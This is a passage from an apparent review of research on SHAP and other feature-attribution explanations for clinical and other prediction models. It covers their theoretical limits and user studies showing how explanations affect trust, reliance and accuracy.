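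The rule for linear models fails for curved relationships. Suppose a model uses only body temperature. Its output is 0.05 at the average temperature of 37 °C and rises on either side, and the average output is 0.10. A patient at 37.5 °C has an output of 0.06 and therefore a share of −0.04. Her temperature is above average and its share is negative, so under the rule, warming her would lower the output, but it would actually raise it.

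Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the shares can work in general. They consider a user who wants to know how the score responds when one feature moves a short distance and the others stay fixed. The user sees the attribution and chooses between two possibilities, for example that the score rises or that it falls. The theorem says

(chance of recognizing a rise) + (chance of recognizing a fall) ≤ 1

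where each chance is for the model on which the user's rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so across all the models considered, no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem covers any method with two properties. First, the shares must add up to the prediction minus the base value. Second, if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the effects of small changes along a path from a baseline to the case.

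Two assumptions also apply. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the background data must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behavior near the patient with a different behavior further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The proof is simple for the temperature model. The patient's share is the model's output for her minus its average output. We can leave the model unchanged between 37 and 38 °C and alter its output only at much higher temperatures. This changes the average, and so her share, but not how the score responds to small changes in her temperature. She can therefore get the same share from a model whose score rises with temperature near hers and from one whose score falls.

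The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for a particular hospital's model. It also leaves out linear models, where the shares reveal the direction. As stated, it doesn't cover decision trees, because their output changes in steps, but a similar construction works for them.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether a user could tell from the attributions which direction of change was better and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the case, including LIME, could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

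They report a similar failure for a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. They say that at x = 1, the sign of the share disagrees with the direction of the model at least a quarter of the time. This holds only under a condition they don't state, such as a background average of zero. With n = 2 and a background value of 0.9 for everyone, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time.

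### Changing the score and changing the patient

Even if an attribution showed how to lower a score, doing so might not help the patient. The concentration of oxygen a patient breathes is among the most important features in eCART. Patients who need more oxygen are sicker, so a high concentration could get a large positive share. Turning the oxygen down might lower the score while making the patient worse.

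As with the asthma rule, the model could still be right about patients who receive the usual treatment. To learn what turning down the oxygen would do, a physician needs a trial or other knowledge of how oxygen affects the body.

The causal value function doesn't remove this problem. It describes how the model's output would change if someone changed something about the patient, which matches the change in her actual risk only if the model stays accurate afterward, and in the oxygen case it probably wouldn't.

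### Features that act together

An attribution also doesn't show whether features act separately or together. Consider two models that score patients on fever and cough, again independent and equally common:

| Patient | Model with separate effects | Model with a joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One symptom | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both symptoms | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Base value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
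| Share of each symptom | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A patient with both symptoms gets the same score and the same attribution from either model. But in the model with a joint effect, losing either symptom drops her to the lowest score, and losing the other then changes nothing.

People who see a list of shares may also add up a few of them to estimate what those features would do without the rest. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) gives a case where this fails, a winner-takes-all game in which a coalition is worth as much as its strongest member. If three features are worth 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 alone, their Shapley values are about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.18. The shares of the two weaker features add up to about 0.12, but together those features are worth 0.20. The paper proposes rescaling the coalition values so that contributions come closer to adding up. But it does this for explanations of a whole model,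 and a user would have to read the shares on an unfamiliar scale.

Interaction indices address the problem more directly by giving a number to each pair of features. With only two features, the index is simply their interaction:

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

This is zero for the model with separate effects and 0.10 for the other. With more features, the Shapley interaction index averages the same difference over the coalitions S that contain neither feature:

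Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

A positive index means the features add more together than separately, and a negative one means they partly replace each other. In the earlier hospital example, a physician could see from the indices that diabetes mattered only in combination with age, which its share of 0.03 doesn't show.

The index also exposes the hidden zero. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 0.25, and splitting it equally gives:

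| Feature | Effect alone | Half of the interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.125 | +0.125 | 0 |
| x₂ | −0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

The physician can now see that the value for x₁ is zero because two opposite effects cancel out. But x₂ still has the largest effect in the table, even though changing it still does nothing.

The main drawback of reporting interactions is the amount to read. eCART's 97 features form 4,656 pairs and 147,440 groups of three. Software that reports only pairs needs a rule for including larger interactions in the pair values, and researchers have proposed several rules that can give different results. Interactions also depend on the scale of the prediction. Features whose effects add up in log-odds will usually appear to interact when we express the prediction as a probability.

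Giving shares to groups of features leaves the user with fewer numbers to read. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that shares for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while shares for groups can. But the user learns only that a group mattered, not how its features combined.

### Asking the model directly

If the physician wants to know what would change a score, she can change the inputs and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the user has stated a precise question. In their experiments, they checked what the attributions suggested by making 20 copies of a case with different values of one feature. Doing the same with temperature for the patient at 37.5 °C would show that the model gives a higher score if the patient's temperature rises.

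However, varying one feature at a time misses joint effects. For a model with 97 features, testing every pair with 20 values of each feature would take about 1.9 million runs, or half an hour at a millisecond per run. Some of the altered patients would also have combinations of values that no real patient could have.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would produce a particular result. In the two-feature example, the smallest change that alters the score is to x₁, and the smallest that raises it above 0.5 is to both features. Unlike the attribution, each answer is correct for its question, but someone has to choose the target result and decide which changes are small and realistic.

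Finding the best change can also be slow. Vidal and Ferry list generating explanations among problems that are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But they note that modern solvers often handle large cases well. A counterfactual also doesn't divide the prediction among the features. A physician who learns that a blood pressure of 110 would have kept the score below the threshold still doesn't know how much the other features contributed to the score. She also can't assume that raising the pressure would make the patient safer.

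### What the numbers do establish

Exact shares do let a physician compare how much each feature changed the output, on average, as it became known.

Under the marginal average, a feature that the model never uses gets a share of zero, so a nonzero share proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. It doesn't prove that the feature affected this patient's score, as the heart rate in the oxygen example shows.

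An attribution doesn't tell a physician whether a mistake in a patient's record changed the model's score. If the recorded body weight is wrong and its share isn't zero, she knows that the model can respond to body weight, but the mistake may not have changed this score. If the share is zero, the mistake may still have changed it. She can find out by entering the correct weight and running the model again.

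The argument that attributions can justify trust assumes that an attribution shows the basis of a prediction. It does so only in the sense of showing how the expected score changes, on average, as the model is given facts about the patient. It doesn't identify the facts that fixed the score, or those that would have changed it. A physician checking a prediction against her own knowledge usually needs to identify those facts, because she wants to know whether the score depends on something she has reason to doubt. An attribution can suggest which features to test, but she has to test them on the model, and the one that matters may have the smallest attribution.

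## Whether attributions make users accept predictions

How well an attribution describes a model doesn't determine whether users accept the model's prediction. A physician may misread an attribution and follow the prediction because of it, or understand the attribution perfectly and ignore the prediction. Researchers measure acceptance, whether or not the prediction is correct, by asking people how much they trust a system or by recording whether they change their decisions after seeing its advice.

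### An average over 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.194 (0.196 in its table) between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it. This correlation is small, with differences in explainability accounting for about 4% of the differences in trust. If half the people in an experiment received an explanation, a correlation of this size would mean that a random person from that half trusted the system more than a random person from the other half about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations made no difference.

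The results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. The spread Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation is between about 0 and 0.4 in most settings, so explanations may have almost no effect in some settings and a moderate effect in others.

The average is hard to interpret. Only 30 of the studies used methods such as SHAP and LIME, so the average isn't specific to attributions. Another 30 measured trust through interviews or observation, and the paper doesn't explain how these produced a correlation. It also gives two different values for the same test statistic, and calls the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the results. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that explanations cause trust, because people who already trust a system may be more likely to call it explainable.

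### Surgeons, physicians and blood products

Experiments that show people advice both with and without an attribution are better evidence. Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. The clinicians read each patient description, made a decision, saw a decision-support system's advice, and then decided again. One version of the system gave only its result, another added a SHAP explanation, and a third added a SHAP explanation and a clinical interpretation. Each version came with six patient descriptions, and the researchers varied the order of the versions so that practice or fatigue would not favor any version.

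They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which Pálfi and colleagues had used to see how far general practitioners (GPs) moved toward QCancer's estimates. If a surgeon plans to order four units of blood, sees a recommendation of two and settles on three, the surgeon has moved halfway to the recommendation, so the weight is 0.5. The measure leaves out cases in which the clinician and the system already agree, because the formula would then divide by zero.

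| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight of advice** | | | |
| All clinicians | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency department | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
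| **Usability score (0 to 100)** | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

(The figures for all clinicians combine the averages for the medical, surgical, emergency and other departments, weighted by the group sizes that the published averages imply: 24, 20, 14 and 5.)

When the clinicians saw only the result, they moved about halfway toward the system's advice, much as the GPs had done with QCancer. When they also saw the SHAP explanation and the clinical interpretation, they moved almost three quarters of the way. The faculty members, who were the most senior, followed the advice least when they saw only the result, but they followed it as closely as the residents did when they saw all three.

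Every clinician used all three versions, so they could probably guess that the researchers expected the fuller ones to do better, and may have responded accordingly. The weight of advice also counts a move toward a bad recommendation the same as a move toward a good one. Its rise from 0.50 to 0.73 shows that the clinicians followed the advice more, which would benefit patients only if the advice was better than the clinicians' own first decisions.

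### Surgeons who approved but barely moved

In the surgical departments, the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Yet the surgeons' opinions of the system improved about as much as everyone else's. Their average usability score rose from 57.9 to 69.1, their trust score from 25.1 to 30.9 and their satisfaction with the explanation from 18.0 to 31.0. With only about 20 surgeons, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on their decisions, although the sample was large enough to show a clear change in their ratings.

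The usability questionnaire is another reason to be cautious about ratings. Clinicians agreed less strongly that the system was inconsistent when it came with explanations (an average of 1.84 out of 5 for the fullest version, against 2.49 for the result alone), although explanations don't make the advice more consistent. A good general impression of the system may have influenced their answers to specific questions.

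Hur and colleagues found that trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance across the whole group. But when Nagendran and colleagues gave intensive care doctors advice on prescribing, an attribution had no benefit over the prediction alone, according to Rago and colleagues. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) add that the doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

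*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared health workers' responses to Covid-19 risk predictions with and without explanations, and found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding. The result closest to a significant improvement was in how much the tool helped people who were unsure what to do (p = 0.056). Depending on the question, 57% to 74% had already answered favorably about the unexplained predictions, which left less room for explanations to help. Those with less expertise found the tool more helpful, even without explanations.

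### What the clinical text added

In the blood-product experiment, adding SHAP raised the average weight of advice by 0.11, and adding the clinical interpretation raised it by a further 0.12. About two thirds of the rise in the usability score came from SHAP. The interpretation therefore affected decisions about as much as SHAP did, but affected opinions of usability less. SHAP made the larger difference to decisions among faculty members and emergency physicians, and the interpretation did among residents, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

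No version included the clinical text without SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether the text alone would have worked just as well.

The text may have persuaded the clinicians by helping them understand the SHAP explanation, or by giving them medical reasons for the advice, much as a colleague would. The second possibility is a problem if explanations are supposed to be faithful to the model. Clinicians would find it persuasive to read that a patient with low hemoglobin is likely to need blood during a major operation, whether or not the model had used hemoglobin in that way.

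In the follow-up study by Pálfi and colleagues, the chart of feature weights had no such effect on GPs. Clinicians may need an interpretation before a chart can influence them. But the two experiments also differed in the type of decision, the doctors and the charts, and any of these could explain the different results.

### SHAP against a simpler method

Rago and colleagues tested whether the content of an attribution matters more than its format. They used QCancer's estimates of the risk of stomach or esophageal cancer, and recruited 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to a healthy 40-year-old's value and records how much the prediction changes.

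One imaginary patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker who had trouble swallowing, and QCancer estimated her risk at 31.9%. The Occlusion-1 explanation attributed increases of 30.8% to the difficulty swallowing, 28.7% to her age, 22.1% to indigestion, 17.7% to smoking and 11.3% to loss of appetite, and a decrease of 2.2% to her body mass index. Each figure correctly gives how far the risk would change if only that feature were different. But they add up to more than 108 percentage points, over three times her predicted risk, because the method counts joint effects more than once.

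The participants nevertheless preferred the simpler method, Occlusion-1. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated both their understanding of its explanations and their trust in them about half a point higher.

Half of the participants saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart and the other half saw it as a list of sentences, while everyone saw SHAP as a chart. The average ratings for understanding were:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
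|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

For the public, the advantage seems to come from the sentences, since the two charts scored about the same. The medical students did not share this preference for text. The researchers also compared the two formats of Occlusion-1 directly and found no significant difference in trust in either group. They conclude that format is often the critical factor, but their evidence is mainly how well members of the public thought they understood the explanations.

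The experiment had no text version of SHAP, because the researchers could not think of one that would be both accurate and manageable. Members of the public might therefore have liked SHAP just as much in sentences. Everyone also received an explanation with every prediction, and the trust question was about the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either method made people more willing to accept the prediction itself.

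Rago and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier research on the format of attributions. In one study, people trusted attributions more as text than as charts. In another, lay users preferred visual explanations but often misinterpreted them.

### Reading the bars without knowing what they measure

Experts misread these charts too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a type of readable model to look for problems in data and models, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Physicians and patients probably wouldn't do better, since these were people who build models for a living.

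Rago and colleagues later tested this with the public and medical students. After each explanation, they asked participants to choose the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For a typical member of the public, the estimated chance of a correct answer was about 32% with SHAP and 24% with Occlusion-1. For a typical student, it was about 24% with SHAP and 39% with Occlusion-1. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and the differences between the two methods were not significant.

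Most participants could still tell which feature mattered most, because they could find the longest bar without knowing what its length measured. Among the public, 72% answered correctly for at least three of the four explanations they saw, as did 86% of the students.

The test may make people look more confused than they were. The correct option described SHAP as "a representative importance" of the feature's value, relative to the baseline value, based on different configurations of the other features. One wrong option was the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature, which is close to how many specialists loosely describe a Shapley value. Participants who chose it would have misunderstood less than those who chose another wrong option, that the percentage was the average risk of patients with that feature.

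### Why clinicians like SHAP

Clinicians tend to prefer SHAP when they compare it with other explanations. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns when a patient's heart failure is getting worse. They showed everyone three explanations of the model's prediction for the same patient: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule based on two blood values. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first.

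Ten interviewees praised how the chart presented the information, and eight liked the overview it gave. One cardiologist said that "visualization beats text" in everyday practice. Since each method had its own format, the interviewees may have preferred a bar chart to a table and a line of text, regardless of how the bars were calculated. Content did matter to some of them, though. The rule was quick to read, but ten found it too simple to be of much use, and the internist reported already knowing what it stated.

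Ten clinicians also said that the SHAP explanation matched their own clinical judgment. The longest bar in the chart was for NT-proBNP, a blood marker that cardiologists associate with heart failure. Readers tend to like explanations that confirm what they believe, and two experienced cardiologists had checked this one for plausibility beforehand. The interviews can't show how the clinicians would have reacted to a chart with an irrelevant blood value at the top.

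Some of them drew conclusions that the chart didn't support. Nine said it helped them judge how accurate the prediction was, although the shares don't measure how often the model is right. One cardiologist would consider the chart when choosing doses of medication, which assumes that what raised the score also harmed the patient. At least seven were unsure at some point how to read the chart, and one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Six people also mistook the table of counterfactuals for a record of how the patient had changed over time.

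Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, predictions of whether Covid-19 patients needed hospitalization. The study compared SHAP with AraucanaXAI, which explains a black box by fitting a small decision tree to cases similar to the patient's, and with a Bayesian network, a readable model that made its own prediction. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%, and one liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts used in emergency medicine.

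Speed may be part of SHAP's appeal. Two of the ten clinicians talked through their reasoning while the researchers timed them. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and more than 30 on a tree.

The clinicians in Pavia agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had picked cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The study can't show whether SHAP caused this, because the clinicians saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, did not record their own decision first, and never judged a prediction without explanations. They might have agreed just as often with the prediction alone. Predictions counted as wrong when they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those cases may have been borderline.

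Smaller surveys found even more enthusiasm. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports in which a language model put SHAP explanations into words increased their trust in predictions about heart rhythm. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6 on seven questions. Neither figure comes from a comparison with unexplained predictions. The blood-product experiment with surgeons also shows that self-reported trust may have little to do with decisions.

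### Explanations in daily use

All of these clinicians were judging imaginary patients or old cases. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 nurses at a Taiwanese hospital that changed from manual to automated scheduling in mid-2023. A model used features such as fatigue and recent overtime to predict how much work each nurse could take on, and an optimization program then drew up the schedule. Nurses could open a SHAP explanation, and 82 of them did regularly. Those who looked at the explanations more often were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456.

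This correlation doesn't show that the explanations made anyone satisfied because, as Shia and colleagues acknowledge, nurses who already liked the system may have been more inclined to explore it. The researchers also didn't test whether the nurses understood what they saw. The SHAP values explained the prediction of each nurse's capacity, so they could account for only part of why somebody had to work on a particular night.

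Nurses' average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 after the change, but a fairer schedule could have produced the same improvement without any explanations. The new system met 88% of their preferences, compared with 72% before. New nurses, who made up 27% of the staff, had been working 42% of the night shifts and now worked 27%.

In Shia and colleagues' study, 148 nurses had adopted the system by the third month, at least 66 of them without regularly looking at the SHAP explanations. This casts doubt on their argument that nurses would have been unlikely to keep using the system without SHAP.

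However, counting how many people open an explanation may miss part of its effect. One manager reported that being able to show the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned an assignment had reduced complaints about unfair schedules. Nurses might accept a schedule more readily if they know their manager can explain it, even if they never ask for an explanation.

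## Whether explanations help users tell right predictions from wrong ones

If an explanation makes users follow a model more often, they make better decisions when the model is right and worse ones when it is wrong. This lowers their overall accuracy if the model is usually wrong and raises it if the model is usually right, even if they are no better at recognizing a wrong prediction.

A good experiment compares people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see the prediction alone, and it scores right and wrong predictions separately. Without the first comparison, a benefit of the prediction could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. In a well-known early study, Lundberg and colleagues (2018) reported that anesthesiologists better anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's predictions with explanations. The study compared this with having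 neither, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people chose between fixed options, such as two diagnoses. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison between explained predictions and predictions alone, those who saw explanations did better by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw explanations would do better than a random person who saw only predictions about 53 times in 100. People who saw explained predictions did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, or about 64 times in 100, so most of the benefit came from the predictions.

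Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, for example from poor randomization or selective reporting. The average effect was 0.28 in the high-risk experiments and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, and chance could easily explain the 0.05.

Attributions had an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of attributions differed significantly from zero. But the three effects did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show that attributions work better than the other two. Besides Shapley values, Haag's attribution category includes heat maps, which color the parts of an image that mattered most to the output.

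Haag did not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so an average close to zero could mean either that explanations hardly affected anyone, or that they helped users when the prediction was right and harmed them almost as much when it was wrong.

### Neurosurgeons and brain scans

For *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents. Each was asked to read 25 brain scans and decide whether the tumor was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. The surgeons gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again, then saw a heat map explaining the prediction and answered a third time. The researchers had compared 16 ways of making the heat map and chosen the one most faithful to the model.

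The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not (p = 0.35). The model's accuracy was about 88%, so the surgeons with help did about as well as they would have by copying its predictions.

The published counts of decisions make it possible to separate the scans the model got right from those it got wrong:

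| Correct decisions | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

The prediction alone improved the surgeons' decisions when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The surgeons switched to the model's answer in 36 of the 94 cases (38%) where they were initially wrong and the model was right, but in only 8 of the 50 (16%) where they were initially right and the model was wrong. They could therefore tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent before they saw any explanation.

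The heat map changed only 13 more decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. In three of the nine, a surgeon who had agreed with a wrong prediction abandoned it, as an explanation is supposed to help users do. In two of the four, a surgeon abandoned a correct answer that matched the model's prediction. These are too few decisions to judge whether the heat map helped.

The heat map also had little chance to affect the surgeons' answers, because they had already answered twice before seeing it. The results for wrong predictions come from only three scans, because the model was right about the other 22.

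The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each heat map matched their own clinical judgment, and the average was 6.1. One heat map for a right prediction got 3.1, while one for a wrong prediction got 6.7. Jin and colleagues chose these two cases as examples and raise a question about the official diagnosis in the second. But if such cases are common, a surgeon who accepted predictions with plausible heat maps and rejected the rest would often be wrong.

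Jin and colleagues think the heat maps failed because they gave no reasons or clinical descriptions that could help a doctor spot a mistake. A heat map can show that the model depended on the edge of a tumor without showing what about the edge mattered. An attribution for a model such as eCART at least names its features, so these results may not apply to it. But a physician who sees that the respiratory rate raised a score still has to work out whether it should have.

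### Sonographers and the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested explanations by example. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart: without the model, with its prediction, and with both its prediction and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model treated as similar, with heat maps marking the regions it had compared.

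The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's prediction, and to 14.3 when they saw the explanation. The second improvement could be due to chance, or to practice, since this was their third attempt. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by accepting its estimates.

Age estimates are seldom exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues counted a participant's reliance as appropriate if she moved toward the model's estimate when it was more accurate than her first estimate, or did not move toward it when it was less accurate. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of the images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, which is not a significant difference. With explanations, participants ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. Greater trust in the model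 could therefore have helped them, but the explanations did not significantly increase their trust or reliance.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Six participants became more accurate with explanations, one of them only slightly, and four became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved.

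One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the predictions. That person's average error rose by 4.4 days. Others were confused when the model compared a fetus with one at a completely different stage of pregnancy. An explanation that looks wrong can discourage users from relying on a model that is more accurate than they are.

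The task was unfamiliar to the participants, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But it does show that an explanation can help one clinician and hinder another who sees the same model and images.

### Lay people and skin cancer

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two much larger experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

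Each participant saw one of four displays. One gave only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. None used Shapley values. The table shows how much each display changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
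|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right did the most harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if the explanations made people follow the model more, whatever it predicted. An explanation that helped people recognize mistakes would have reduced the losses in the third column. The differences between the heat map and the prediction alone are small and could be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, the written explanation lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035).

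The written explanation had the best overall result only because the model was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised the result by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would lower the overall result for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

The written explanations were also not faithful to the classifier, because a separate model, GPT-4V, produced them after the classifier had made its prediction. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a recognized warning sign. A lay person had no good way to tell that this was a weak reason.

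Of the three, the heat map is most like a SHAP chart, and it changed decisions least. SHAP could still be more harmful, because clinicians in the blood-product experiment followed the advice more when they saw SHAP, and most when it came with a clinical interpretation.

### Primary care physicians and skin disease

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses, which was much harder than choosing between two answers. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation.

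Zewe reports in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the prediction. Their average was highest in that condition, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explanations improved the physicians' diagnoses, and only weak evidence that explanations made the diagnoses worse.

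Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, because a physician can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a lay person uses it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would have followed bad advice without lowering her score.

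The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task to compare people with different levels of expertise. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images the model also got right, and they found more such people among the students. But this measure partly reflects knowledge, because a student who ignored the model and recognized only the easiest diseases could also count as deferential.

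The written explanation may also have helped the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanation, compared with 0.08 with no help. A physician who realizes she may be wrong can ask a dermatologist, so this could benefit patients even if her own diagnosis doesn't improve. For lay people, the explanation made confidence match accuracy less well when the model was wrong.

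### A bail model that used race

The models in these experiments were usually right, so following them was reasonable. Other researchers have given people a model they should reject and tested whether an explanation could keep them from noticing the model's faults.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted.

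Next, they showed 41 of the students either the actual model or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The actual model | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two wanted features | 88% |

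Each explanation was another set of rules that imitated the whole model, and all three matched its predictions at least 97% of the time. An explanation could leave out race and gender and still match the model this closely because other features in the records are correlated with them. The students therefore could not tell from the high agreement that an explanation had left out the features they objected to most.

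Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough. The earlier survey may also have made them more alert to race and gender. But the difference between about 10% and 70% or more is too large to be due to the small samples.

The result applies most directly to explanations that imitate a model. SHAP with the marginal average runs the model itself, so it would normally give race a share if the model used it. But software that displays only the largest shares could still leave race out, and the user couldn't tell.

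As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students question the explanation software, for example about how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. This fits the earlier conclusion that users learn more by testing a model than by reading a fixed explanation, but six people are too few to show how well the remedy works.

### True but useless detail

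The bail explanations misrepresented the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate information could also mislead. Their model's only rule was that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

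The researchers divided 83 online participants into three groups. Each participant reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the university where computer scientists developed the model. The second also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and short profiles of similar candidates.

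All of this information was correct, but it didn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair. The charts covered every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results, not the model's predictions, so participants could not see that the model would have predicted that every Black man would fail.

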